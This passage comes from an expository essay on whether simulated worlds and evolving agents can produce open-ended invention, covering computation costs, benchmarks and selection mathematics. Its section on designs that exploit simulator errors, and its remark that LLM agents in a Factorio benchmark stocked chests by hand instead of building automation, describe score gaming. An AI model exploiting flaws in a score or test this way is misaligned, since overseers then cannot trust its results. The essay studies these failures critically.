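1. It makes randomly altered copies of courses that their walkers already handle well. It throws out the copies that are too easy or too hard for the present walkers, and keeps the most unusual of the rest.
2. It trains every walker on its own course.
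3. It tries walkers out on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

Swapping walkers between courses was essential. POET produced walkers that could complete difficult courses, but the same training method failed when it started on those courses directly or worked up to them through a series of gradually harder ones. Sometimes the solution came from a walker that had trained on a different course, and nobody could tell in advance which walker that would be.

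The first version of POET described each course with a few numbers, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Enhanced POET* that this method would eventually run out of new courses, so they replaced the numbers with a neural network that can draw much more varied terrain. Every course was still a stretch of ground to cross, so a walker might get very good at that but would never have to pick anything up.

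DeepMind's *XLand*, a set of simulated three-dimensional worlds, generated both the landscapes and the rules of the multiplayer games that agents played there, with goals such as getting one object close to another or staying out of an opponent's sight. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports how DeepMind trained agents there in successive generations, each of which began by learning from the previous generation's best agent. The agents never saw a human play. They failed completely at only a small percentage of the games that DeepMind had kept out of the training, and people could not do those games either.

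The XLand agents did much better on unfamiliar tasks than the hide-and-seek agents had, which suggests that varied problems produce more general skills. But the unfamiliar games came from the same generator as the familiar ones, with the same kinds of object and goal. Agents could find their own ways to reach a goal, but they could not add new kinds of object or goal to XLand.

### Sixty thousand agents and no score

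Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have since gone back to selecting agents by survival instead of by a score, with far more computing power than Ray had. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes populations of more than 60,000 agents on grids of up to about a million squares. Each agent has a small neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers and no memory. The agent has to collect water, energy and "biomass", the material agents are made of, and once it has enough it can produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its network. Agents never learn during their lives, so behavior changes only by mutation and selection.

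The clearest result came from a world with sea on one side and dry land on the other. Agents that strayed inland usually failed to find their way back and died there, leaving their biomass out of reach of the others. In one population this slowly emptied the sea of food, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In another population, whose agents had a compass, some began walking inland to eat and then returning to the water around step 150,000. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach of biomass.

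This behavior, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining, may be less clever than it sounds, because on an island or an isthmus, walking steadily east or west always leads back to water. All four populations with a compass evolved mining there, but only two of four did beside a lake and three of four along a channel. The others died out. The researchers suspect that mining evolved less often in those places because no equally simple rule works there.

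Mining evolved more reliably in larger worlds. On the beach, every population with a compass evolved mining on grids of 256 by 256 squares or more, while populations in smaller worlds were more likely to go extinct before they could. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, explains in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that a large population is less likely to be wiped out by an early accident. Eyesight also helped. Agents that could see a seven-by-seven patch of squares moved less and ate more than blind ones, and about three quarters of their attacks killed.

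Once the miners cleared the beach, however, their population stayed much the same for the remaining 1.8 million steps. Walsman wants to know what it takes to evolve a virtual octopus or bird, and whether that requires a bigger world or just a better-designed one, but he told John that "we don't know yet."

### Notes that outlive their authors

In March 2026, Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin described *TerraLingua*, an artificial society of agents. Each agent ran on an LLM, so it began with language and a good deal of human knowledge. Twenty of them started on a 50-by-50 grid, where they had to find food, could have children, and died after at most 100 steps. They could also leave written notes, which other agents could read, edit or destroy. The LLM never changed, so a population could preserve what it learned only in the notes.

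In the standard version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. Agents wrote notes that drew on earlier notes, and the longest such chain in a run averaged 175 links. They wrote food maps, rules for sharing energy, and a wiki. Late in one run, some agents issued orders to report to a "command hub", and others answered with manifestos for independence.

When the researchers urged the agents to be creative, each agent wrote nearly twice as many notes, but they neglected to eat and the populations died out after about 108 steps. In another version, agents could write notes but not read existing ones. Those populations survived longest, 2,251 steps on average, but their chains of notes stayed short. For knowledge to build up, then, populations had to last a long time and agents had to be able to use what earlier agents had left behind.

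TerraLingua comes closest of these systems to the way human technology accumulates. But its agents presumably got the idea of wikis and manifestos from their training text, so the experiment is poor evidence that such institutions can arise without human examples. The notes also could not carry out actions. One agent created an "energy share hub" and wrote on it that activating it would transfer 10 units of energy, but this would not have worked, because energy passed between agents only through the "give" and "take" actions that the researchers had programmed.

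### How can anyone tell whether novelty continues?

It can be hard to tell by watching a system whether it is still inventing, so researchers have tried to measure this. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics, which count a population as still inventing if it keeps producing new components that persist for longer than chance would explain. In 1997 Bedau and colleagues applied this test to Evita, a system similar to Tierra, and concluded that such systems lack the signs of open-ended evolution that living systems show. But the result depends on which components the researchers choose to track.

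Enhanced POET avoids that choice by comparing how the solvers perform. It runs all its walkers, past and present, on a new course and ranks them. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among tall stumps. If the ranking differs from those on earlier courses, the new course probably poses a new kind of problem, regardless of how it looks. Wang and colleagues then count the courses that were new when they appeared and were later solved. By this standard, invention has stopped once the count stops rising. The measure is attractive because it would work for almost any kind of problem, but it can only detect differences that change how the existing walkers rank.

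TerraLingua has no solvers to rank, so it used an LLM to score each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes. Most notes got 0. The first note in one run, "Hello, I'm alive!", got 5 because nothing came before it. Because simple notes can score this high, TerraLingua also measured how complex the notes were and how long the chains of borrowing between notes grew.

Compression is an easier way to estimate complexity, since a repetitive pattern compresses to a smaller file than an intricate one. But random static hardly compresses at all, so it scores higher than any organism. Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, used compression on Lenia, a world of smoothly moving patterns that often look like microbes. They compared selection for stability alone with selection that also favored patterns unlike the others. After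 2,500 generations, the second method had raised diversity by 0.9% and lowered complexity by 1.1%. They interpret the lower complexity as a sign of more modular structure, but it could as easily mean that little had changed. More convincingly, they warn that a truly open-ended system would eventually produce novelties outside any measure fixed in advance.

### Why the novelty runs out

Researchers offer four main explanations for why most of these systems stall: the world is too small, the task is fixed, the system cannot represent larger or more complex things, or it has had too little computation.

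The Kempner experiments are the best evidence about the effect of world size. Small worlds lost promising populations to bad luck, and larger worlds prevented this. But in the populations that survived, a larger world did not lead to a steady series of new behaviors after mining and hunting. Size seems to make an invention more dependable once the world allows it, but not to add much to the range of possible inventions.

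A fixed task limited both Avida and hide-and-seek. Avida's programs had no logic functions left to evolve after the ninth, and the hiders had little left to discover after they had locked all the boxes. But Tierra had no set task and still stalled, so removing the task is not enough. POET is harder to classify because it keeps changing the problems, but every problem is to get a walker across the ground, which *TerraLingua* counts as a fixed objective.

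The hardest explanation to rule out is that the experiments used too little computation. Hide-and-seek agents that learned from smaller batches of games never reached the fourth strategy in the time available, and the two strategies that surprised the researchers appeared only after hundreds of millions of games. All these experiments also used far less computation than natural evolution. A neural network needs roughly two operations per adjustable number to make a decision. If 60,000 Kempner agents with 20,000 numbers each made a decision on every one of two million steps, their networks would perform about 5 × 10^15 operations. Ajeya Cotra's estimate for the evolution of intelligence is 10^41, roughly 10^25 times as many. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that simulated evolution can't produce anything more impressive.

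More computation alone is not enough either. The Avida populations without stepping stones tried more genomes than the successful ones and still failed. The original POET described each course with a few numbers, so no amount of computing would have let it produce a course that those numbers could not describe. Wang and colleagues make the general point that even with the right algorithm, innovation will stop if the domain is limited. *TerraLingua* similarly criticises older artificial life, whose worlds it considers too thin to build on.

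This last explanation is the most convincing of the four, but it is incomplete. Text can describe almost anything, yet most of TerraLingua's notes were repetitive, and a note describing a machine did not produce a working one. These systems mostly lacked the physical effects through which, in natural evolution, one new thing makes others possible. For example, a protein that pumps protons creates a difference in concentration that can drive a motor. The explanations also overlap, because a richer world takes more computation, and nobody has yet run a very rich one for very long.

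### Made from the parts provided

The limits are plainest when the products stand next to the materials.

| System | What the designers supplied | Most elaborate products |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Machine instructions, memory and a self-copying program | Parasites, and programs that exploited parasites |
| Avida | 26 instructions and a self-copying program | Programs that performed nine logic functions |
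| Hide-and-seek | Boxes, ramps and walls; moving, grabbing and locking | Forts and box surfing |
| POET | A two-legged body and a way to draw terrain | Gaits for difficult courses |
| XLand | Objects, landscapes and the elements of games | Skills that worked in unfamiliar games |
| Kempner worlds | Sensors; moving, eating, attacking and reproducing | Trips inland for food, and hunting |
| TerraLingua | An LLM, food and written notes | Linked maps, rules and manifestos |

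These systems invented behaviors, small programs and, in the last case, documents. Some of these were unexpected, and no one had supplied a design for a parasite or for box surfing. But no system produced a new material, a new kind of joint or a motor. The closest thing to a built object is the forts in hide-and-seek, which agents built from ready-made boxes that were reset to random positions for the next game.

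This is a much narrower kind of invention than the one that produced ATP synthase. Evolution made that machine out of proteins, which fold into a huge variety of shapes and do different chemistry depending on their shape. The hide-and-seek agents could not build anything comparable however many games they played, because they had no way to take boxes apart or fasten them together.

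## What world, bodies and goals would a simulation need?

A simulated world could produce a rocket or a molecular machine only if its rules included the physics that makes such devices work. Its inhabitants would need bodies that can build the parts, and something would have to keep half-finished versions from disappearing. Worlds with only boxes, ramps or a grid of food are far from meeting these requirements.

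### Physics or a list of recipes

A rocket flies because burning fuel heats a gas, which expands and pushes the rocket forwards as it shoots out of the back. A simulation that leaves out these effects can only contain something *called* a rocket. In the building game Minecraft, for example, players make a firework rocket by combining paper with gunpowder. This works because a designer wrote a rule that the two make a rocket, and the game never calculates how gunpowder burns.

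Molecular machines depend on different physics, so a simulation would need atoms that attract, repel and bond with one another, and water molecules that constantly collide with everything. This thermal motion is violent at the scale of a protein, and a design that doesn't allow for it will jam or break apart.

Materials must also combine freely, so the rules should determine what happens even when an agent mixes two things the designer never thought of mixing. Games with recipes don't allow this, because nearly every combination that isn't on the list does nothing. If a game has thirty kinds of item and each recipe takes two different ones, there are only 435 pairs, and an agent could find every invention by trying them all.

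Factorio is a game of this type. The player builds larger and larger factories and can eventually launch a rocket. A technology tree, which is a chart of inventions and what each one requires, covers the whole route to the rocket. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) turned the game into a test for LLM agents, which play by writing short programs. At each step the agents receive a report on the technology tree, including prerequisites and the resources each technology requires. An agent that launched a rocket would therefore have followed a recipe rather than invented rocketry, though it would still have had to work out how to lay out the factory, which is a real design problem.

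The project page for *Factorio Learning Environment* gives results for the best models of September 2025 and calls them "shockingly bad at playing Factorio" by human standards. For the first time, some succeeded at tasks in the harder half, which can involve more than a dozen linked ingredients. But many moved materials by hand or stocked chests in advance instead of building an automated production line, so the test requires agents to leave the factory alone for 60 seconds before it measures the output.

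*Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026) describes a simpler and much faster game in the same style. The agent has 2,000 time steps to build a rocket from 100 hulls and 100 engine units, which is too many to make by hand. The researchers trained ten small neural networks from scratch for 10 billion steps each, and rewarded 25 achievements along the way. None of the networks finished the rocket, and their average levelled off at 17.7 achievements. The agents learned to make and place machines but not to arrange them so that one fed the next, and no achievement rewarded connecting them in a particular way. A fixed script written by the researchers built the rocket on all sixteen maps they tried.

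Agents have done far better in Kerbal Space Program, a game that computes thrust, fuel, drag and heat instead of looking up recipes. Vals AI's *Time Horizon Index* (2026) gives each agent 120 hours to attempt thirty missions, starting with a landing on the game's version of the Moon. The agent writes both a file that describes the vehicle and a program that flies it. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.33%, after completing the first 27 missions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 90.50%. GPT-5.5, an earlier model from Astra's developer, scored 8.33%. Vals AI estimates that a skilled person would need 90 to 120 hours for the first 28 missions. Each score comes from a single campaign, but the gap between 8% and 90% is too large to explain by chance.

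These agents designed the spacecraft themselves, since the game contains no list of vehicles that work. But they chose engines and tanks from a catalogue, started with a reference craft, and had presumably been trained on a lot of text about rockets. More importantly, they could not have invented a new engine in the game, because its programmers fixed the thrust and weight of every engine in advance.

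Likewise, any simulation can produce surprises only about things that its rules don't list. Factorio can produce a surprising factory, and Kerbal Space Program a surprising vehicle. A simulation would need rules for chemistry to produce a surprising new fuel, and it would have to compute the motion of atoms to produce a new molecular machine.

### What one second of molecular motion costs

The standard way to compute that motion is *molecular dynamics*. The program works out the force on every atom, moves all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. The steps have to be short enough to follow the fastest vibrations. A bond to a hydrogen atom vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so a step can usually cover only about one femtosecond. One simulated second therefore takes about 10^15 steps, and a bigger computer cannot do them all at once because each step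 depends on the one before it.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, designs supercomputers solely for simulating the motion of atoms. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that the 512-node version of the lab's latest machine can simulate 100 microseconds of the motion of a million atoms per day. At that speed, simulating one second would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

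A million atoms of water fill a cube about 22 nanometres on a side, roughly enough room for one ATP synthase and its surroundings. The enzyme's shaft turns about a hundred times a second, so Anton 3 would need a hundred days to simulate a single turn. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, and simulating those 20 minutes would take Anton 3 about 33,000 years, even if a bacterium had only a million atoms.

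Real bacteria have far more atoms. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer model of Syn3A, a bacterium that biologists have stripped down to 493 genes. The model contains more than six billion atoms, including the water around the cell. The real cell takes 105 minutes to grow and divide. If computing time rises in proportion to the number of atoms, Anton 3 would need about a billion years to simulate one generation.

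Newer hardware isn't much faster. In 2024 the chip company Cerebras announced that one of its plate-sized chips had reached 1.1 million steps a second, 20% more than Anton 3, with 7% of the power. At a femtosecond a step, simulating one second would still take 29 years. The chip simulated metals, and Sandia Lab News (2024) lists protein folding only as something that further enhancements might allow.

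Most scientists have access to much less computing power. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation* offers outside researchers a 64-node Anton 3, which can simulate microseconds of motion per day in systems of several million atoms. According to the National Academies' *Proposal Evaluation for Allocation of Supercomputing Time* (2026), 54 projects share about 330 days on it for the period after April 2026, and none gets more than 9.1 days.

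The trend in simulation length is more encouraging. *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023) reports that the first simulation of a protein, in 1977, covered 8.8 picoseconds, and that several since 2010 have reached the millisecond range. That is about a hundred million times longer. Simulating one machine for a full second would take another thousandfold increase. Evolving such machines would take much more computation, because each of an enormous number of variants would need its own simulation.

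### Cheaper simulations and what they leave out

Anton 3's figures also come from simplified physics. Standard protein simulations treat chemical bonds as fixed. That is usually good enough to show a protein changing shape, but the function of ATP synthase is to form a bond, so a hundred days of computing would show its shaft turning without producing any ATP.

To let bonds form and break, the program has to calculate or approximate quantum mechanics, which is much slower. Many chemists now use neural networks trained on earlier quantum calculations to predict the forces. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports 109 million atom-steps a second for fast networks on one graphics card, so a million atoms would advance 109 steps a second. More general networks need more computation. In *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026), ten steps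 of only 22,000 atoms took about 8.5 seconds.

Simulating less detail also saves time. Stevens and colleagues replaced groups of up to four heavy atoms, with their hydrogens, by single beads, which makes a simulation about a thousand times faster. Their cell still needed 561 million beads, and in 2023 the standard software could not run it. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a later model of the cell, built at half its real diameter to keep the work manageable. Using beads also loses information. For instance, the simulation can't show a stretch of protein refolding, and details of how proteins stick to one another may be wrong.

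Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) went further and did not model individual atoms at all. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, they simulated the whole life cycle of Syn3A, from copying its DNA to dividing in two. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, and the simulated cells divided, on average, within two minutes of when real cells do.

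| Simulation | What it contains | Computing time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Moraes | A million atoms, fixed bonds, 512 special nodes | 27 years |
| *Wisevolve Potential Engine* | A million atoms, learned forces, one graphics card | 290,000 years |
| *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* | 22,000 atoms, general-purpose learned forces, one 12-part node | 27 million years |
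| Thornburg and colleagues | A whole cell, no individual atoms, two graphics processors | 82 seconds |

The times for learned forces assume one femtosecond per step. They also come from single cards or nodes, so they don't measure what a large supercomputer could do.

The cell simulation needs so much less computation because the team used its own knowledge of the cell instead of simulating the physics. The researchers had to account for every gene, protein and chemical reaction in the cell, and they checked the results against experiments as they went. This works well for studying a cell that already exists. But a mutant protein with a new function could never appear in the simulation, because the program can't work out what an unfamiliar protein would do.

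A simulator that learns to take longer steps might escape this trade-off. Olsson, Schreiner and Viguera Diez (2025), in *Transferable Generative Models Bridge Femtosecond to Nanosecond Time-Step Molecular Dynamics*, work on models that jump ahead by nanoseconds, which would cut the number of steps by a factor of up to a million. But such models learn from ordinary simulations of known molecules, so they are least trustworthy for molecules unlike those in their training data, which are the ones an inventor would care about.

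Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Foundation-Model Supervision of Distilled Potentials for Million-Atom Molecular Dynamics*, show how errors in a simulation can go unnoticed. They trained small, fast networks to imitate a larger one, then used the larger one to check every atom in simulations of up to a million atoms. In molten silica, the average error looked fine, but in one spot two oxygen atoms had come impossibly close together. Checking a random 1% of the atoms would have missed this 94% of the time. Retraining on the worst spots removed about three quarters of the large errors, but it made the small networks only as accurate as the larger one, which has errors of its own.

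### Designs that exploit the errors

A rare error in a simulator may do little harm when a scientist is only watching. It is much more dangerous when a search selects for high scores, because the search will tend to find any error that raises the score and breed from the designs that exploit it.

William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists to evolve new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search quickly found arrangements with extremely low energy, in which every atom sat at the same point. The physicists patched their model, but the search then found arrangements that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this story and 31 others from researchers in the field.

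In another case, Robert Feldt was evolving a system to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. His program scored designs partly by how little force they put on the plane and pilot, and it produced near-perfect results almost at once. The evolved designs applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. Soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and colleagues exploited a subtler flaw. To save computing, the simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, and their feet sank into the ground during the long steps before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the feet out, which added energy that let the robots vibrate along the floor at high speed.

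Other failures came from the fitness function rather than the simulated physics. Karl Sims wanted creatures that could walk and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds, but he got tall, stiff towers that fell over. A real tower would fall in the same way. Selecting for survival instead avoids that mistake, but it doesn't fix bugs in the simulator, and it favors agents that exploit them just as much.

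Because of the reality gap, the most impressive simulated design for a molecular machine is also the one to trust least until someone has made it. Researchers can narrow the gap by checking the best designs with a slower, more accurate method, as Liu and colleagues did, or by testing some of them in a laboratory. Natural evolution has no such gap, since bacteria had to work in the real world from the start. The gap would matter less if the simulation produced a capable inventor rather than a finished design, because an agent that had learned to experiment could discover that the real world was different and adjust.

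### Where would an accurate simulation come from?

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy Lee argues that people who expect superintelligence have learned the wrong lesson from computer chess. A chess program can improve by playing itself because a computer can reproduce chess exactly. Nobody has an equally exact set of rules for the real world, so somebody has to measure it. Lee thinks this is a more fundamental problem than bugs or slow computers. A reader of Understanding AI quotes him as saying that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation." If he is right, an AI can't avoid slow experiments by practising in a simulated world, because it would need those experiments to build the simulation.

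Research on Syn3A, which is about the simplest cell there is, supports him. When Stevens and colleagues modelled it, 91 of its genes still had no known function, and nobody knew where in the cell 66 of its proteins belonged. The Illinois team needed new laboratory measurements to find out how far its DNA replication had got and whether it divides evenly, and more computing on the old data would not have been a safe substitute.

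The amount of data a simulation needs depends on what it simulates. The laws that govern electrons and nuclei have been known for about a century, and models that learn the forces between atoms train mostly on quantum calculations instead of laboratory measurements, so a computer can produce much of the data for molecules from theory. The calculations are approximate, and people needed many experiments to arrive at the theory, but they don't have to repeat those experiments for each new molecule.

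The requirements also depend on the learner. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which agents enter unfamiliar game worlds and must work out the rules. Astra wrote the rules down as compact logical statements and planned with them, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This is weak evidence about chemistry, because game worlds have short rules that somebody wrote, but it shows that a good learner can build a usable model from very little experience. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research on human experts to reach a similar view, that prediction has real limits but AI could still be much better than people at mental simulation.

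Lee's argument is therefore a strong objection to simulating a living cell or a society from scratch, but a weaker one to simulating a small rigid molecule, where the main obstacles are the amount of computation required and the errors in the approximations.

### Bodies that can make things

Even if the physics were good enough, the agents could discover only what their bodies let them make. Better physics would not have helped the hide-and-seek agents, which could only move, grab and lock things.

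In a construction-kit simulation such as Kerbal Space Program, agents can join parts in an enormous number of ways. Most of the resulting vehicles have never existed, but none of the parts is new. To make a rocket engine from ore, an agent would need to dig, heat materials to well over 1,000 °C, shape and join metal, mix chemicals, and measure the results. People can't do most of this with their bare hands, so they used tools, which they made with earlier tools.

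James Watt had a working design for his steam engine by the late 1760s, but he couldn't get a large cylinder round enough for the piston to seal. In the mid-1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem with a machine developed from his method for boring cannon. It could bore a cylinder more than a metre across with an error no greater than the thickness of a coin. A simulated world would also need to let more accurate tools make more accurate parts, which could then be used to make still better tools. In the hide-and-seek simulation, by contrast, an agent's grip was no better after 400 million games than at the start.

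Control over single atoms would be the most general ability, since it could in principle make any stable arrangement of matter. Scanning-probe microscopes can already move individual atoms, but building this way is slow. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, and a machine that placed a million of them every second would take 1.6 billion years to finish. If the machine could also copy itself, fifty doublings would produce about 10^15 machines, which together could then build the gram in less than a minute. Cells prove that some molecular machinery can copy itself. In a simulated world where machines could not do this, agents with perfect control over atoms might never make anything large enough to notice.

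Tools are of little use if the knowledge of how to make them dies with the maker. Genes can carry some know-how, such as how a spider builds its web, but they change slowly and can't record what an animal learns during its life. Written notes avoided this problem in TerraLingua. Similarly, Vals AI clears away its Kerbal Space Program agents' spacecraft after each mission but lets the agents keep their designs, flight programs and notes, so they can build on a launcher that reached one moon when they design the next.

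Giving agents a memory doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. The *Factorio Learning Environment* lets them save pieces of code as reusable tools, but of the models tested in September 2025, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did so regularly. The others kept rebuilding everything from the basic commands.

### What should the agents be rewarded for?

Even with suitable physics and bodies, a simulation needs a rule for which half-finished inventions survive. *Direct competition* keeps whatever beats current rivals. It produced the long series of strategies in hide-and-seek, and it is very good at refining an existing idea. But a better idea is usually discarded because its first version loses to a refined version of a worse one.

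A *minimal standard for survival*, as in Tierra and the Kempner worlds, is more lenient. An agent only has to stay alive and reproduce, so it can carry many odd traits. This lets early versions of a trait persist, but it doesn't steer the search toward any goal.

A *reward for novelty* keeps things because they differ from what came before. Natural selection can have a similar effect. Lehman and colleagues point out that some traits are an advantage only while they are rare, which pushes a species towards variety. But useless novelties vastly outnumber useful ones, and agents may neglect survival to pursue novelty, as some of TerraLingua's did.

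The last option is a *long-term goal*, such as a reward for reaching orbit. This is nearly useless for blind search because every early attempt scores zero, as in the Avida runs without stepping stones. The designers can add rewards for milestones, as Beurskens and colleagues did with their 25 achievements, but this puts the technology tree back into the world as a scoring rule. A long-term goal is useful on its own only when an agent can make a plan and stick to it through many failures.

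### From a thrown stone to orbit

These differences are easiest to see in a single line of descent. Agents on a simulated planet with realistic chemistry might fight over land by throwing things at one another. An agent that can hit an enemy from beyond the enemy's range has an advantage, so competition should reward faster and faster projectiles, though it is an open question how far their weapons would advance.

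Ignoring air, a projectile launched at the best angle on flat ground travels a distance of v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the pull of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Over long distances the curve of the planet matters too. If R is the planet's radius and the target lies at an angle θ around it, the lowest speed that will reach the target is given by

v² = 2gR × s / (1 + s), where s = sin(θ/2).

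| Weapon | Rough range | Lowest launch speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thrown stone | 100 metres | 31 metres a second |
| Arrow | 300 metres | 54 |
| Gunpowder rocket, early 1800s | 3 kilometres | 170 |
| German V-2 rocket, 1944 | 300 kilometres | 1,700 |
| Soviet R-7 missile, 1957 | 8,000 kilometres | 6,800 |
| Anything aimed at the far side of the Earth | 20,000 kilometres | 7,900 |

For a target on the far side of the planet, s is 1 and the formula becomes v² = gR, which gives the speed of a circular orbit just above the ground. So on a planet with enemies everywhere, a contest over range rewards more speed almost up to orbital speed. History supports this, since the Soviet Union launched the first satellite on a modified R-7, a missile its engineers had designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

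Competition for longer-range weapons stops much earlier in a small world. In an arena a kilometre wide, no agent gains anything by launching a projectile faster than about 100 metres a second, which is not much faster than a good bow can shoot. Extra range is also useless unless the agents can find and hit distant targets. A simulated world meant to produce rockets through warfare would therefore need to be enormous and have long-range scouts or maps, as well as the chemistry.

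The intermediate steps are a bigger problem than the distances. Gunpowder was useful long before anyone had a good rocket. Chinese alchemists came across it by the ninth century, probably while looking for medicines, and soldiers could set things on fire with even a weak mixture. The fire arrows and gunpowder rockets that followed each had some military value.

The break comes at liquid fuel, because the first liquid-fuelled rocket was useless as a weapon. By the late nineteenth century, guns with rifled barrels could outshoot rockets, and armies had largely given rockets up. In March 1926 the American physicist Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which stayed up for two and a half seconds and landed 56 metres away. A simulation that selected designs by their success in war would have eliminated it immediately, along with the whole line that led to the V-2 and the R-7.

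Goddard's rocket would have fared differently under the other goals. Under a minimal standard for survival, he could have carried on as long as he ate, which is roughly what happened, since he had a university post and a small grant. A reward for novelty would also have favored his rocket, because nobody had flown anything like it. But neither goal would have given him a reason to build a bigger one, which he had because he wanted to reach space and had calculated that a rocket could do it. Once he and others had shown some progress, competition again drove development. The German army began to pay for liquid-fuelled rockets in the early 1930s, partly because the Treaty of Versailles restricted its heavy guns.

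One history isn't enough to show that the gap was unavoidable. Solid-fuel rockets later reached orbit too, so gradual improvements to gunpowder rockets might have led there without any stage at which the rocket was a worse weapon than a stone. But the chemists who developed modern solid fuels already had missiles in mind, and no army took the slower route. The last step, from a missile to a satellite, again brought little advantage in direct combat. Satellites were useful because people could use them to spy, relay signals and impress others. In a simulated world, that step would benefit the agents only if they had some use for those things.

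## How does planned invention differ from blind search?

Goddard kept working on a rocket that was useless as a weapon because he had calculated that a bigger one could reach space. Evolution can't preserve a design because of what a later version could do. But people often exaggerate this difference by treating evolution as pure luck.

Random sampling draws every design afresh, without learning from earlier failures. Evolution also makes changes blindly, but it keeps the ones that help and builds on them, so it can be faster by dozens of orders of magnitude. Planned invention differs from both because a model guides the choice of what to try.

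### Jumps and steps

Suppose an invention needs k separate changes, and each trial has a probability p of producing any particular one of them. If only the finished invention is useful, all k changes have to appear in the same trial. The chance of that is p^k, so it takes about 1/p^k trials on average. If each change is useful as soon as it appears, the search can keep it and look for the next. Each change then takes about 1/p trials, and the whole invention takes about k/p.

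If an invention needs five changes and a blind guess at each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, making all five in a single jump, with no reward along the way, takes 10^15 trials, while making them in five rewarded steps takes 5,000. If someone understands the problem well enough that one guess in ten is right, the single jump takes only about 100,000 trials.

| Trials needed for five changes | Blind guesses (p = 1/1000) | Informed guesses (p = 1/10) |
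|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10^15 | 100,000 |
| One at a time, keeping each | 5,000 | 50 |

Evolution needs fewer trials when it moves down the table, which is possible only where the intermediate forms are useful. A planner uses knowledge to move right, and can often move down as well.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, does the same calculation for an example that Richard Dawkins made famous. A combination lock has 23 wheels of 26 letters each and opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Trying one random setting a second, someone would need about 10^25 years to open it. If each wheel stuck once it showed the right letter, this would take about ten minutes, even if the wheels had to stick in a fixed order. If they could stick in any order, it would take about a minute and a half, because all the wheels would be tried at once. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of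 time for evolution*, use this last case to answer the claim that life has not had enough time to evolve. They calculate that the number of trials grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence.

These calculations assume that the changes are independent and equally likely, and that the search detects each one it finds and never loses it. If correct letters slip too often, Arthur's lock is no better than random guessing. The intermediate forms also have to survive. Turning HEAD into TAIL takes four letter changes, but if every stage must be a real word, Arthur's route takes five (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL), and some pairs of words may have no route at all. Unlike life, the lock has a single target, which somebody chose in advance.

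The calculations also assume that every trial costs the same, which understates how much evolution can search. A failed rocket can cost millions, while trillions of bacterial trials cost only as much as the broth the bacteria grow in. A bacterium makes any particular change to one letter of its DNA roughly once in 10^10 copyings. If 5 × 10^30 microbes had each divided once a day for three billion years, they would have made about 5 × 10^42 copies. If they had all started with the same gene, four particular changes would have occurred together, by luck alone, about five hundred times. Five together would need 10^50 copies and would almost certainly never have occurred. Evolution can therefore find a few simultaneous changes by brute force, but each extra change multiplies the number of copies needed by ten billion.

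Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, studied larger gaps, where a population has to pass through useless sequences before it finds a useful one. They proved that in many such cases the expected time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if the population starts only a few steps from its target. DNA has four letters, so once most of a sequence is correct, a random change is much more likely to spoil a correct letter than to fix a wrong one. Running many searches in parallel doesn't solve the problem unless the number of searches is exponentially large.

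Blind search can succeed by repeatedly restarting near the target. When a cell accidentally duplicates a working gene, the spare copy is free to change. If its changes lead away from a new function, another duplication can supply a fresh copy. Most copies never acquire the new function, but with enough restarts, one probably will in a reasonable time. This fits what biologists have inferred about the flagellum, whose parts seem to be altered copies of parts that already did something else.

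### How common are working molecules?

Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, estimated how often a random protein has a particular function. They made about 6 × 10^12 proteins, each a chain of 80 amino acids in random order, and looked for ones that would bind to ATP, the cell's fuel molecule. They found four kinds, which resembled neither one another nor any known natural protein. Their estimate was that about one random sequence in 10^11 has a given function such as binding ATP.

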